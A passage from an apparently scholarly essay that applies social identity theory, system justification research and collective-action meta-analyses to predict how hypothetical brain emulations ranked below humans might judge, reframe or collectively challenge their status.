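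Several historical cases fit the main prediction. Among Māori, belief that social change was feasible predicted how strongly people favoured their own group, and Black nationalism in developing countries may have shown Black Americans that a different ranking was possible. Bettencourt and Bartholow (1998), in *The Importance of Status Legitimacy for Intergroup Attitudes Among Numerical Minorities*, interpret South Africa in the same way. As Black South Africans became more educated, they probably began to question the fairness of white wealth beside severe Black poverty. Organisations such as the United Democratic Front then realised that collective action could change the structure. These cases are weak tests of the prediction because the researchers interpreting them already knew the outcomes, and in South Africa better education would have made it easier to organise even if nobody had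 changed their mind about fairness.

### Three questions about fairness

An emulation could answer "yes" to one of these questions about its rank and "no" to the others:

- *Does the group deserve its rank?* An emulation might believe that a copied mind is worth less than a born one, and that humans therefore deserve more respect.
- *Does this individual belong in the group?* An emulation might accept that owned emulations rank low but insist that the company promised it freedom, so it should not be one of them.
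- *Did somebody decide the matter fairly?* An emulation might accept a judge's refusal of citizenship after a proper hearing, and resent the same refusal from an official who had not read the application.

An emulation that thinks it was placed in the wrong group can appeal, and if it wins, it moves while the ranking of the groups stays the same. An individual appeal can't settle a complaint that the whole group is ranked unfairly. Naomi Ellemers, Henk Wilke and Ad van Knippenberg separated these two kinds of injustice in their 1993 experiments on low-status groups. Members identified more strongly with their group and competed more with other groups when the group as a whole had been treated unjustly than when they had been unjustly assigned to it as individuals. A million emulations who each thought they had been misplaced would therefore threaten human status less than a thousand who thought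 humans had treated emulations as a group unfairly.

Fair procedure can make a poor result easier to accept. Tajfel and Turner cite a 1974 study by Caddick in which a losing group accepted the winners' superiority when it saw the contest as legitimate. Huo and colleagues (2005) describe one explanation, the group-value model. When an authority treats people politely and without bias, they infer that the group it represents respects them, and when it is rude or biased, they infer that the group doesn't value them much. The model applies to authorities from a group that people identify with. An emulation that still thought of itself as a citizen of its old country would probably be hurt by an insult from one of that country's judges, whereas one that no longer cared about the country might only mind losing the case.

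Doubts about legitimacy can also change how the higher group sees itself. *Expected Hierarchical Integration Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group as Less Competent* reports experiments with Chinese participants on the common tendency to see a high-status group as more competent and a low-status group as warmer. This pattern appeared when the hierarchy was legitimate. When it was illegitimate, members of the lower group rejected the other group's superiority, and members of the higher group stopped claiming to be more competent, perhaps out of shame and sympathy. If humans reacted similarly, a scandal about how companies had obtained the brain scans used to make emulations might weaken humans' confidence in their own superiority, as well as emulations' patience with their low status.

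Some people contest a low position even when their group accepts it. Jiménez-Moya, Rodríguez-Bailón and colleagues report earlier research in which people who identified strongly with a disadvantaged group still favoured collective action when the group described its situation as fair and deserved. A survey showing that most emulations were content could therefore miss the few who were about to start a movement.

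### Turner's experiment with arts and science students

Turner tested part of the argument about stability on 144 male undergraduates, who worked in groups of three. In each session, two groups discussed the same issue, supposedly as a measure of verbal intelligence, and then rated the work of both. Turner looked at how far the students favoured their own group in these ratings. He varied three things:

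- *Importance.* Half the groups consisted of arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence mattered for them. The other half were science students, who did not.
- *Similarity.* Half the sessions paired two arts groups or two science groups, and the other half paired one of each.
- *Stability.* In the "stable" condition, the students heard that arts students were definitely superior in verbal intelligence and science students definitely inferior. In the "unstable" condition, nobody said that either was better.

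If a settled ranking discourages comparison, arts and science groups should have competed less with each other after hearing that arts students were superior. The results roughly fit this prediction. When the ranking was stable, groups showed more bias against another group from their own field than against one from the other field, but when it was unstable they showed no more bias against their own field, and sometimes less.

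Other results were harder to interpret. Arts groups were more biased than science groups overall. This could be because they cared more about verbal intelligence, but in half the sessions they had also just heard that they were better at it. Overall, groups were more biased against similar opponents on some measures but not on others. Tajfel and Turner call the data "relatively complex" and claim support for only some of their expectations.

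The "unstable" condition is also a poor model of a shaky ranking, because it included no official ranking. An emulation that knows the law ranks it below humans, and thinks the law might change, is in a different position from a student who has been told of no ranking. The experiment also did not vary legitimacy, so it did not test the prediction that people reject low status fastest when the ranking seems both unfair and changeable. The 48 groups were spread over eight combinations of conditions, with about six in each, which may be one reason the results were untidy.

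### What emulations would remember agreeing to

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects the first emulations to come from destructive scans of well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers. He expects destructive scans of the most promising young children to follow soon after. The volunteers would not expect to become slaves, and they would live in a world that forbids slavery and would at first try to prevent their enslavement. Hanson says he cannot offer much assurance about later attitudes because so much will change. He does not discuss whether the volunteers would see their position as legitimate, so any answer has to be an inference from research on people.

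Two emulations in the debt arrangement could have the same job, wage and repayments but have entered it differently. One agreed to the debt before its scan, while the other signed up to be a free worker and was made liable for the cost of its creation by a later law. A table of legal rights would show no difference between them, but the second could complain of a broken promise. To predict whether an emulation will think its position fair, an assessor therefore needs to know what the scanning company promised and who changed the terms, as well as the present arrangement.

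Consent can make a low position look fairer, because humans can point to an agreement that the emulation remembers signing. But a volunteer who agreed to be copied once may not have agreed to a million copies, and agreeing to run at human speed does not cover experiencing a thousand years of work within a few calendar years. Consent is also weak evidence that emulations as a group deserve less respect. Someone who knowingly takes a badly paid job may still think the job deserves more respect than it gets.

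A child scanned at six could not have meaningfully consented, and would have no memory of adult rights to compare with its position. It might grow up seeing the ranking as natural, but once it understood what had happened, it might decide that its parents and the company had wronged it from the start.

#### Remembered rights

Emulations of the adult volunteers would remember voting, changing jobs and taking a landlord to court. Unlike most people who live under a caste system, they would have experienced equality, so they should find it much easier to conceive of a cognitive alternative to the ranking.

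Tajfel (1978), in *The Social Psychology of Minorities*, describes people who went through a milder version of this change. He helped to run an essay competition for African, Asian and West Indian students in Britain, about their attitudes to the "colour" problem before and after they came. Many of the West Indians had thought of Britain as the "mother country" and expected their language and education to win them immediate acceptance. British people treated them as different, in ways both subtle and obvious, and the students slowly formed a new group identity. Some wrote that their Black consciousness was born in Britain. The evidence comes only from students who chose to enter the competition, so it does not show how common the experience was. But volunteers who were respected professionals before they were scanned, and were then treated as equipment, would lose more status than the students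 did, and they could not go home.

Remembered rights might not make the ranking look unfair, however, because an emulation also remembers what its original thought of emulations. A volunteer who had regarded them as useful software would wake up as an emulation with the same opinion. It might quickly change its mind, or it might conclude that it was now software too. Whether the original's contempt or its expectation of respect would be stronger is among the hardest things to predict about early emulations. They would also bring the political norms of their era, and Ellemers and Scheepers (2025), in *Intergroup relations*, use the prisoners' revolt in the BBC Prison Study to illustrate how the norms of the time affect conflict between groups.

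The memories would also age at different rates. An emulation that had run at a thousand times human speed for twenty calendar years would have last voted 20,000 subjective years ago, and the vote might mean very little to it. A new copy of the original scan would remember voting as if it had happened last year. An employer who kept making copies from that scan would therefore keep getting workers with a fresh sense of loss. To avoid this, the employer could copy an emulation saved after it had settled into its new life, or choose people to scan who were likely to accept low rank.

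### What could make the ranking look changeable

Suppose emulations produce 1% of a country's income, and their output doubles every year relative to that of humans. After seven years they would produce about 56% of it. Humans might well feel that their position was slipping. But an emulation running at a thousand times human speed would live through 7,000 subjective years in that time, and would notice hardly any change from one year to the next for most of them. The trend could therefore make humans feel insecure long before it gave fast emulations much hope.

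Economic weight also gives emulations less reason to think they could change the ranking if somebody owns them. If their owners collect the income, humans get richer as emulations produce more, and both groups may see this as confirming the ranking. Emulations that keep their income can hire lawyers, buy hardware and refuse to work, so each increase in their share of the economy gives them better reason to think they could change the ranking.

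If a court agrees to hear an emulation's complaint, the system may look fairer even if the emulation loses. The ranking also looks less stable, because the hearing indicates that the question is open and that another emulation might win. An assessor who counted court access only as a reason for contentment would miss this second effect. Where a legislature has forbidden courts to recognise personhood in machines, as Utah's has, emulations would have less reason to hope for a favourable ruling. They might still hope for repeal, since a law passed in one legislative session is plainly a human decision.

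Rival jurisdictions could matter even more. If one country gave emulations the vote and nothing terrible happened, emulations everywhere would have a working example of a different ranking, much as Black Americans may have had in newly independent states. Free emulations might also be able to move to that country by transmitting themselves, and some of the most dissatisfied would probably do so instead of organising at home. Owned emulations would more closely match Tajfel and Turner's conditions for rejecting low status, because they could learn about the alternative but could not leave.

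### Whether people at the bottom defend the system

System justification theory gives a reason to expect less discontent. Its central claim is that people want to think well of their social system, as well as of themselves and their group. These wishes are compatible for people at the top but conflict for people at the bottom, because a fair system seems to imply that they deserve their position. One way to resolve the conflict is to defend the system.

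Brandt, Kuppens and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective status and perceived legitimacy across countries*, tested a strong version of this claim. The status-legitimacy hypothesis predicts that, at least in some conditions, people with low status will think the system *more* legitimate than people with high status do. Part of the reasoning is that people feel uncomfortable when a system disadvantages them and their own acquiescence helps sustain it. This discomfort should be worst when they seem to have had a choice, and they can reduce it by deciding that the system is fair. An emulated mind that volunteered and signed the scanning contract would be in this position. On this view, its consent should make it an especially keen defender of human rule.

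Brandt and colleagues surveyed 12,788 people in 66 samples from 30 countries. Participants placed themselves on a ten-rung ladder of money, education and respected jobs. They also answered questions about whether society was fair, how much they trusted the government, how much confidence they had in institutions such as the police and courts, and whether differences in power and status between groups were legitimate.

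Contrary to the hypothesis, people higher on the ladder thought the system more legitimate, and the estimated relationship ran in this direction in every country. The difference in perceived legitimacy between the bottom rung and the top was about 15% of the scale. This is less than two percentage points per rung, so someone near the bottom may think the system only slightly less fair than someone in the middle does.

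The researchers also looked for conditions that might reverse the relationship, and found none. It did not reverse among people who felt they helped to keep society unequal, which is some evidence that consent would not turn emulations into defenders of their own low rank. It also did not reverse in countries with more civil liberties, where people should feel more strongly that they have a choice. The gap between high- and low-status people was wider in those countries.

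So the strong claim was poorly supported, but many people with low status still regard the system as reasonably fair. Brandt and colleagues examined who these people were and found that those who believed in social mobility saw the system as more legitimate. If emulations resemble them, a route to freedom could make the whole ranking look fairer even to emulations that have not yet taken it.

In the survey, people with low status who thought the ranking stable saw less legitimacy, although social identity theorists had expected them to accept a ranking more readily if they thought it would last. Brandt and colleagues suggest that people may find an inequality harder to accept when they believe it will never change. They also note that their two-question measure of stability could be more reliable. In Malaysia, answers to the two questions were slightly negatively correlated. Even so, an assessor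 who finds that emulations think their rank permanent should not infer that they think it fair.

These surveys measured beliefs only once, so they cannot show whether a change in one belief causes a change in another. Most participants were students, none was owned by anyone, and their average position on the ladder was 6.03, above the middle. People much nearer the bottom might answer differently.

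#### Fairness of what?

Who defends the system also depends on which system the researcher asks about. *The status-legitimacy hypothesis revisited* (Sengupta, Osborne and Sibley, 2015) used a national sample of 6,162 people in New Zealand. Asians and Pacific Islanders, who have lower status there than Europeans, rated relations between ethnic groups as fairer than Europeans did, as the status-legitimacy hypothesis predicts. But these two groups did not support the overall political system more than Europeans did, and Māori supported it least of all.

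One possible reason for the Māori result is that Māori lived in New Zealand before the state existed, and in 1840 signed a treaty with the British Crown that they have long accused it of breaking. If so, emulations that remember full rights and a broken contract might resemble Māori more than they resemble recent immigrants. The study did not test this explanation. It shows more clearly that a general question about whether society is fair could miss what an emulation thinks of the ranking of humans over emulations. An emulation might think the courts are excellent but that ranking is absurd, or the reverse.

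#### The social identity theorists' reply

Social identity theorists accept that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system, but they deny that a separate motive to defend it is needed to explain this. *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* (Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues, 2023) offers several explanations based on social identity theory alone. One that Brandt and colleagues discuss is hope for the group. People who identify strongly with a low-status group may support a system because they expect the group to rise within it over time.

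The survey gives the hope explanation some support. Overall, people who identified more with their social class saw the system as more legitimate, but among those with very low status the relationship was indistinguishable from zero. The explanation needs to hold for those people to account for the most puzzling cases. Rubin, Owuamalam and Russell Spears, who proposed it, were also among the survey's many authors.

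The two accounts imply different reactions to bad news among emulations. Suppose that emulations support the existing courts and laws, and then a constitutional amendment bars them from voting for a century. Their support should fall sharply if it came from hope that emulations would gradually gain respect, but it might survive or even grow if it came from a need to believe that the system is fair, since they would now be stuck with it. The survey's result for stability gives some support to the hope account, because low-status people who thought that nothing would change were more critical. A prediction that emulations will stay quiet should therefore take into account what they expect for emulations as a group, as well as how fair they say things are now.

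### Evidence to collect for each judgement

An assessor should ask emulations separately whether the ranking looks fair and whether it looks open to change, then compare their answers with records that do not depend on what they are willing to say.

| Judgement | Question for emulations | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| The group deserves its rank | Do humans deserve more respect than emulations? Why? | Reasons that emulations give when talking among themselves |
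| The individual belongs in the group | Should you, in particular, be in this position? | The scanning contract, later changes to it, and the treatment of similar emulations |
| The procedure was fair | Did the people who decided hear your side and apply the same rules to everyone? | Transcripts of hearings, written reasons, and the outcomes of appeals |
| The ranking is stable | How likely is a different ranking within twenty subjective years? Within ten calendar years? | Emulations' share of income, recent rulings, pending bills and foreign laws |
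| A cognitive alternative exists | What arrangement could replace this one, and how would it come about? | Whether unrelated clans name the same alternative and the same steps |

The question about stability needs both periods because a fast emulation may expect great changes in calendar time but none that it will live to benefit from. The question about alternatives should be open-ended, since a list of options might suggest an idea that the emulation would not otherwise have had.

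Counting copies as separate respondents would make a survey look far more precise than it is. If *n* copies of one original answer a question, and the correlation between their answers is *r*, they provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated people. A thousand copies are equivalent to about two unrelated people at a correlation of 0.5, and about ten at 0.1. It is therefore better to question a few copies from each of many clans than many from one, and to include both new and long-running copies, because their memories of human rights may differ.

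Owned emulations also have good reason to tell an owner that everything is fair. When respondents may be afraid to answer truthfully, survey researchers sometimes have each one toss a coin in private. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails answer truthfully, so no single "yes" reveals what a respondent thinks. If a proportion *y* says yes, the proportion who believe it is about 2*y* − 1. If 70% of emulations said yes to "Is the ranking unfair?", about 40% would think so. The method works only if nobody else can see the coin, and an owner who can inspect everything in an emulation's surroundings could see it. An outside body would have to run the survey on hardware that the owner did not control, and the emulations would have to believe that it had.

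## Predicting when emulations would redefine what counts

An emulation that cannot leave its group and sees little chance of changing the ranking may turn to social creativity and reframe the comparison with humans. Observers could easily mistake this for contentment, because wages, laws and ownership stay the same.

### A new quality to compare

In the hut-building study by the French psychologist Gérard Lemaine, which Tajfel describes more fully, both groups of boys knew that chance alone had decided who got the better materials. The boys with the worse materials put a small fenced garden around their hut, then argued with the other boys and the adult judges. They conceded that the other hut was better, but insisted that a garden counts as part of a hut and that they were clearly superior in that respect.

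A group that invents a new standard, like the garden, must first get its own members to accept it and then persuade the higher-status group. Tajfel expects the second step to be harder because the higher-status group's good opinion of itself also depends on how the two groups compare.

Emulations might choose craft or long memory as a new standard for judging status, though this is an inference. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation could spend 300 subjective years translating a single poet and finish in under four months. No human has ever had that long to get good at anything. Other emulations could easily come to admire such work, because many of them could do something similar. Human critics might like the translation but not agree that it has any bearing on how emulations should rank.

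Speed may not help emulations' standing much, though it looks like the more obvious thing to be proud of. Tajfel notes that musical and athletic success had long been part of the stereotype of Black Americans without improving their standing, because people treated these gifts as irrelevant to everything else they believed about the group. He also mentions publications of the National Front, a British far-right party, that called Jews intelligent and self-sacrificing. This praise made the party's warnings of a Jewish plot more dire. Humans could likewise admire an emulation's speed without thinking better of it in other ways, or they could fear its speed. Speed also costs money, so an emulation that fell behind on its hardware bills would lose this source of pride just when it needed one.

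### A reversed value

The reversal behind "Black is beautiful" led many Black people to stop straightening their hair or lightening their skin. Milder reversals may be common. Tajfel and Turner cite Peabody's 1968 finding that even when groups agree on which traits each has, the group with a trait rates it more favourably than other groups do.

If humans look down on emulations for having no biological body, then by inference emulations might answer that they do not age or catch diseases, and that those with a backup can survive a fatal accident. They might also take "copy" as a compliment, reasoning that only a very good worker would be copied a million times. They might give up human touches, such as a face that ages or a voice slowed to human pace when no human is listening, which would be the equivalent of leaving one's hair alone.

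This reversal would appeal to some emulations much more than others. One made from a recent scan remembers swimming and eating, and may see talk of freedom from the body as making the best of a loss. An owned emulation would find it hard to celebrate lacking a body, because that also allows its owner to pause or delete it. The idea should therefore catch on first among free emulations that have been running for a long time.

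Groups can also revive something valuable from their past. Tajfel's most dramatic example is Hebrew, which in about thirty years became the first language of well over two million people. Emulations have no shared past apart from their originals' lives, so they would have to invent their traditions, as he thinks the women's movement largely did. This could happen quickly, because emulations running at a thousand times human speed would experience thirty years in about eleven days.

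### Somebody else to compare with

People can also stop comparing themselves with the group above. In a 1972 study by Rosenberg and Simmons that Tajfel and Turner cite, Black people who compared themselves with other Black people had higher self-esteem than those who compared themselves with white people. A free emulation that could afford to run only slowly might take comfort from comparing itself with owned emulations, and an owned one from comparing itself with copies that its owner had paused. Both might look down on chatbots, which imitate people without being copies of anyone. These examples are also inferences.

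Comparison with a worse-off group is likely to matter most when the inequality concerns money, jobs or housing. Tajfel and Turner argue that few poor groups would accept poverty as a virtue, but that it is easier to bear beside somebody poorer. There are exceptions, such as "being poor is pious", which Van Bezouw, Van der Toorn and Becker (2021) include among their examples of reversed values in the research review *Social creativity*. An emulation would probably find poverty even harder to praise than a human does, because money buys its thinking time.

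This comfort harms the group ranked just below. Tajfel and Turner connect it with the racism of poor white people. They also note that French Canadians, who had recently gained a more assertive identity, were apparently more disparaging of other minorities than English Canadians were. Free emulations could become the harshest critics of owned ones, or even oppose their release.

Owners might encourage this. According to Hogg, a psychologist whom Van Bezouw and colleagues cite, dominant groups can protect their position by getting the groups below to compare themselves with each other. An owner of emulations could create a lower group by running a few thousand copies in worse conditions where the rest could see them. This would probably work better between clans than within one, since a copy that sees its double suffering knows that it could easily have been chosen instead.

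### When people turn to reframing

*Achieving Positive Social Identity* (Jackson and colleagues, 1996) reports three experiments comparing members of groups with an undesirable distinguishing feature to members of groups without one. People in the groups with the undesirable feature distanced themselves from their group, a form of individual mobility. They also reframed their position by rating the feature as less undesirable and their group more favourably on other qualities. As predicted, they were more likely to reframe when they could not change groups. Being able to change groups affected distancing in a more complex way than predicted.

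The Chinese experiments on warmth and competence show in more detail what people concede when they reframe. China's household registration system classes citizens as rural or urban, and urban people have higher status. In *Expected Hierarchical Integration Reduces Perceptions of a Low Status Group*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2017) had students from both backgrounds rate rural and urban people from 1 to 7 on 20 traits, half about warmth and half about competence. The 57 students in the first study only gave ratings. In the second, 129 students first read an article that described moving to the city as either increasingly common or very difficult. In the third, 120 students read either that the registration system was legitimate and would stay, or that it was illegitimate and would go.

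| What students read | Competence: urban | Competence: rural | Warmth: urban | Warmth: rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | 4.69 | 3.72 | 3.27 | 4.60 |
| Moving is difficult | 4.77 | 4.48 | 3.85 | 4.89 |
| Moving is common | 4.79 | 4.76 | 4.15 | 5.19 |
| The system is legitimate | 4.97 | 4.67 | 4.00 | 5.13 |
| The system is illegitimate | 4.66 | 4.83 | 3.96 | 5.20 |

The results for moving followed the same pattern as those for legitimacy. Students rated urban people as more competent when moving seemed difficult, but not when it seemed common. They rated rural people as warmer by at least a full point whatever they read. So when the ranking looked weaker, the rural group still claimed the better character but did not concede that urban people were more able.

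The evidence for this shift is not strong. The main statistical test compared the pattern of ratings between the two articles. If the articles had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one in the second study would turn up about 19% of the time, and one at least as large as that in the third about 6%. Students who read that moving was difficult still tended to agree that a rural resident could, in principle, easily become an urban one, with an average rating of 4.74 out of 7. The articles in the third study also changed both the fairness of the system and its expected life, so it is unclear which mattered.

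Researchers also disagree about whether imagining a different ranking makes people more or less likely to reframe. According to Van Bezouw and colleagues, Tajfel thought people needed some idea of an alternative before they would reframe or compete, whereas many later researchers expected reframing mainly when people saw no alternative. Neither view fits all the results. A 2020 study of women and leadership by Scheifele and colleagues found no link between reframing and perceived stability, and found less reframing among people who thought the ranking was legitimate. In surveys of East Germans, perceived legitimacy did not predict reframing.

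An online study described by Van Bezouw and colleagues gives a rough idea of how common reframing might be. Hispanic Americans read about their group's persistently lower wages, along with an argument that lower education levels justified the gap. About 37% reframed in some way, for instance by stressing family values over income or saying that money was not very important. Most did not, even though the ranking was presented as lasting and fair. It would therefore be much too confident to predict that all emulations in such a position would console themselves with craft and memory.

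### How reframing keeps the peace and how it can end it

A clan of emulations that earn barely more than their running costs could feel better by coming to see themselves as the finest craftsmen who have ever lived. This would not change their wages or the law, and it might leave them less interested in changing either.

Van Bezouw and colleagues report that experiments Becker published in 2012 found this effect in people. Participants, who included women, students and unemployed people, felt that their group was less deprived when they compared it on a new quality or with a group that was worse off, and this made them less willing to join collective action. The samples were small, between 55 and 126 people each, but the effect appeared in several groups. If it holds for emulations, an owner might prevent a good deal of unrest at little expense by sponsoring a prize for emulation craftsmanship.

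Reversing the value of a despised trait was the exception, as it did not change how willing participants were to act.

Outside the laboratory, such reversals have sometimes accompanied a challenge. When Erdoğan, then Turkey's prime minister, called the protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park *çapulcu*, or marauders, they took the word as their name and protest increased. In Quebec, a political party adopted the French slogan for "Masters of our own house", and laws favouring French came later. Van Bezouw and colleagues warn against drawing too much from examples like these, because failed attempts at change seldom get much attention.

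Pride may also help a group improve on the original measure. Derks and colleagues describe how a losing sports team can turn its attention to team spirit and then play better. An emulation workforce that took pride in its solidarity might similarly become better at bargaining, even if nobody had intended that.

The review attributes these different outcomes to how people use reframing. They use it to cope when they expect the ranking to last, think it at least partly fair, and doubt that their group could change it. They then tend to make claims that don't challenge the ranking, such as being friendlier than the group above or better off than ten years ago. They use it to question the ranking when they think their group can achieve something and already see its position as political. They are then more likely to embrace the trait that others despise.

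Higher-status groups also use social creativity when they praise a lower-status group for some virtue that has no bearing on rank. Humans who called emulations wonderfully loyal might mean it kindly and still help to keep their status low.

Van Bezouw and colleagues offer this scheme as hypotheses for others to test. They also think that how stable a ranking looks can lead a group to reframe it, and that reframing can in turn change how stable it looks, so a group may start reframing for one purpose and continue for another. For example, emulations who began calling themselves copies as a joke could find, some subjective years later, that the name had given them a common cause.

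### What humans would have to accept

Tajfel and Turner expect tension to rise when the new value threatens the higher group's lead. Some values would barely threaten it. Humans could agree that emulations are patient, for example, and still think themselves superior. But suppose that emulations came to judge a mind by how much it had experienced. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would gain eighty years of experience in about 29 days. Humans who accepted that standard would have to rank themselves below any emulation that had run at that speed for more than a few weeks.

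Claims about skill might be nearly as awkward. People tend to associate high status with competence, so Van Bezouw and colleagues expect low-status groups that are only trying to cope to claim some kind of warmth, at least in individualistic countries. Emulations could be unusual in doing most jobs better than humans while ranking below them. If they said so with pride, humans would have to justify their own higher rank.

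A higher group can stop valuing whatever the lower group is good at. Tajfel mentions evidence that jobs lose prestige as more women take them, and notes that people of high rank used to change their fashions once those below copied them. Humans might similarly stop valuing translation once emulations excelled at it. When a higher group cannot do this, Tajfel expects it to stop the lower group's new claim or deny that it is valid.

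Tajfel and Turner suggest that blocking a group's attempt to distinguish itself leads to open hostility, though they had not tested this. A literary academy that barred emulations from its prizes could therefore turn a fairly harmless source of pride into a grievance.

### Telling reframing from resignation and early mobilisation

Van Bezouw and colleagues cite several studies in which people whose low position was unlikely to change accepted it without doing anything to feel better about their group. A quiet population of emulations might therefore be redefining what counts, resigned to its position, or starting to organise. The signs below are inferences from the research on people.

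| What to observe | Reframing | Resignation | Early mobilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to humans' claim to be superior | Concede it and point to something else | Concede it and leave it there | Dispute it, or blame a rule that humans made |
| Usual comparison | Poorer emulations, or their own past | Hardly any between groups | Humans |
| Audience for the group's claims | Mostly other emulations | None | Humans who could change the rules |
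| Use of spare time and money | Crafts, festivals, private slang | Individual amusements | Legal advice, shared funds, contact between clans |
| Imagined future | A prouder group in the same position | More of the same | A better position for the whole group |

The most useful sign is probably what emulations concede. Lemaine's boys granted that the other hut was better, and the Chinese students granted that urban people were more competent until they read something that made the ranking look weaker. If emulations who used to say "humans are wiser, but we work harder" drop the first half of the sentence, that would suggest they no longer accept the ranking. The signs can conflict. The boys conceded the hut but took their case to the judges, and that choice of audience shows they already wanted more than consolation.

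To find out how emulations imagine the future, an assessor could borrow a method from Beryl Geber, whose work Tajfel describes. She asked African schoolchildren in Soweto, under apartheid, to write their own future autobiographies. Many of them tied their personal future closely to that of Africans as a whole, and wrote more about doing something for the group than about individual success. A resigned emulation would presumably write about its next job. Most questionnaires on reframing give participants the strategy in the question, as Van Bezouw and colleagues point out, so they cannot show what participants would have come up with themselves. An open task like Geber's avoids this problem.

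The assessor would also have to survey the emulations often. If they run at a thousand times human speed, a month between surveys is about eighty years of experience, long enough for a group of translators who take pride in their work to become a political movement and then break up. One survey per subjective year would mean one about every nine hours.

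## Predicting when emulations would challenge humans together

Emulations move from social creativity to social competition when they stop conceding that humans are superior and begin to dispute it. Tajfel and Turner expect a low-status group to compete when its members still identify with it and still see the higher-status group as worth comparing themselves with. This prediction does not specify what emulations would compete for, or whether they would go to court or break the law.

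### Competing for prestige or for resources

Suppose emulations earn 10 and humans earn 20 for the same work, and emulations can choose between two settlements. One raises emulations' pay to 14 and humans' pay to 28. The other pays both groups 12. Emulations who mainly want money should take the first, and those who mainly want equal standing should take the second.

Turner distinguished "realistic" competition from social competition. In realistic competition, two groups want the same scarce thing, such as land or wages. In social competition, each group wants to compare favorably with the other, which can happen even when nothing scarce is at stake.

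Turner and Brown tried to separate the two in a 1976 experiment in which children decided how to divide payments for taking part. Although the researchers had checked beforehand that the sums mattered to the children, the children's choices depended more on getting ahead of the other group than on getting as much as possible for their own. They were also less fair to a group whose performance they could compare with theirs than to one where the comparison was irrelevant.

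Losers should also react differently depending on what the contest was about. Tajfel and Turner expect people who lose a fight over resources to resent the winners, because they have lost something they wanted. But people who lose a contest for prestige, like the losing group in Caddick's study, may accept the result if they think it was fair. Emulations who lost a dispute over hardware prices would therefore probably stay angry longer than those who lost a literary competition.

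Most real disputes are about both prestige and material gain. Tajfel and Turner give the example of workers who don't want higher pay themselves but try to stop others from catching up with them. This looks like a dispute about prestige, but the pay gap probably brings other advantages too. Similarly, the vote would give emulations both honour and a say in the price rules for hardware. An assessor could ask whether they would accept the money without the honour, or the reverse.

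### Action inside and outside the rules

*The Psychology of Collective Political Protest* (Abrams and Randsley de Moura, 2002) describes Wright, Taylor and Moghaddam's scheme for sorting responses to injustice. People may do nothing, or they may act for themselves or for their group, either within society's rules or outside them. An individual might work harder, which is within the rules, or cheat, which is not. A group of emulations could stay within the rules by petitioning, suing or striking lawfully, or break them through unlawful strikes, sabotage or violence.

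Becker and Tausch emphasise in *A dynamic model of engagement in normative and non-normative collective action* that the rules in question are those of the dominant system, not those of the protesters. The same act can therefore be normative or non-normative. A free emulation that stops work may be on a lawful strike, but an owned emulation that does so defies its owner's legal control. A forecast that owned emulations would break the rules might mean only that they would do what free workers are allowed to do.

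Whether people accept an act also depends on the setting. Teixeira, Spears and Yzerbyt (2020), in *Is Martin Luther King or Malcolm X the More Acceptable Face of Protest?*, mention the Femen movement in France. Going topless is legal and ordinary on many European beaches, but when Femen's members stood silently in museums and churches with slogans on their breasts, people saw them as extreme and the police made arrests. Similarly, humans might not mind a million emulations pausing for maintenance, but be frightened if the same million paused in protest.

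### Identification, injustice and efficacy

The most widely used account of why people join such action is the social identity model of collective action, which van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) proposed in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*. In this model, the three main causes are identification with the group, a sense that the group suffers an injustice, and the belief that joint action can succeed (efficacy). Identification makes people readier to act, and it also makes them more likely to see injustice and to believe in their group's power.

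Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated the strength of each link from 27 samples (3,084 people) in which researchers had measured all three causes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, the direct link from identification to action was 0.21. Identification also predicted injustice (0.26) and efficacy (0.19), and each of these predicted action at 0.28. The indirect links add 0.26 × 0.28 + 0.19 × 0.28, or about 0.13, for a total of 0.34. More than a third of the relationship between identification and action is therefore indirect, through injustice and efficacy.

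The full analysis covered 182 samples. A later one, *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021), combined 1,235 effects from 403 samples and 123,707 people. It added a fourth motive, morality, which includes the conviction that something is wrong no matter which group it happens to. The table gives each motive's average correlation with collective action. The 2021 figures come from the study's online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*.

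| Motive | 2008, all measures | 2021, attitudes and intentions | 2021, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 0.38 (64 samples) | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Injustice | 0.35 (65 samples) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 (53 samples) | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Morality | not included | 0.36 | 0.35 |

If half the people in a population identify strongly with their group and half the people protest, a correlation of 0.30 means that 65% of the strong identifiers protest, compared with 35% of the others. A correlation of that size is useful for predicting what a large group will do, but predictions about a particular emulation would often be wrong. The correlations for behaviour are also mostly lower than those for intentions, so if we surveyed emulations about whether they would protest, we would probably overestimate the power of the motives.

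Some versions of each motive predict action better than others. In the 2008 analysis, feelings such as anger and resentment had a correlation of 0.49 with action, compared with 0.34 for the judgement that the group's treatment is unfair. Identifying with a movement had a correlation of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for identifying with the disadvantaged group itself. Identifying with an emulation rights movement would therefore predict a collective challenge to humans better than identifying with emulations as a group.

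Van Zomeren and colleagues also compared disadvantages built into the structure of society with those caused by a particular event or decision, such as a rise in tuition fees. Injustice and efficacy predicted action less well when the disadvantage was structural. Injustice's correlation with action fell from 0.41 to 0.28 and efficacy's from 0.39 to 0.25, while identification's barely changed (0.40 and 0.39). Ranking below humans would be a structural disadvantage, while a new tax on emulations' hardware would be more like the fee rise. If emulations resemble people, injustice and efficacy should predict who will oppose the tax better than they predict who will challenge the ranking.

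#### Limits of the evidence

Few of the studies can show causation. In 2008, van Zomeren and colleagues found similar correlations in studies that allowed causal conclusions and studies that did not. But in the 2021 supplement, only 6 of the 264 identification samples classified on this point allowed such conclusions. The correlation for identification was higher in unpublished samples (0.50) than in published ones (0.38), so researchers do not seem to have inflated the average by leaving weak results unpublished.

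The people studied were also mostly free to protest. *Resistance in Repressive Contexts* (2021) points out that researchers had worked almost exclusively in democratic societies, where activism is relatively safe. Emulations whose owner can pause or delete them for protesting would face much greater danger than most of these participants did. According to social identity theory, identifying with a group mobilises people only once they can conceive of an achievable alternative, so it may have little effect on those who see no hope.

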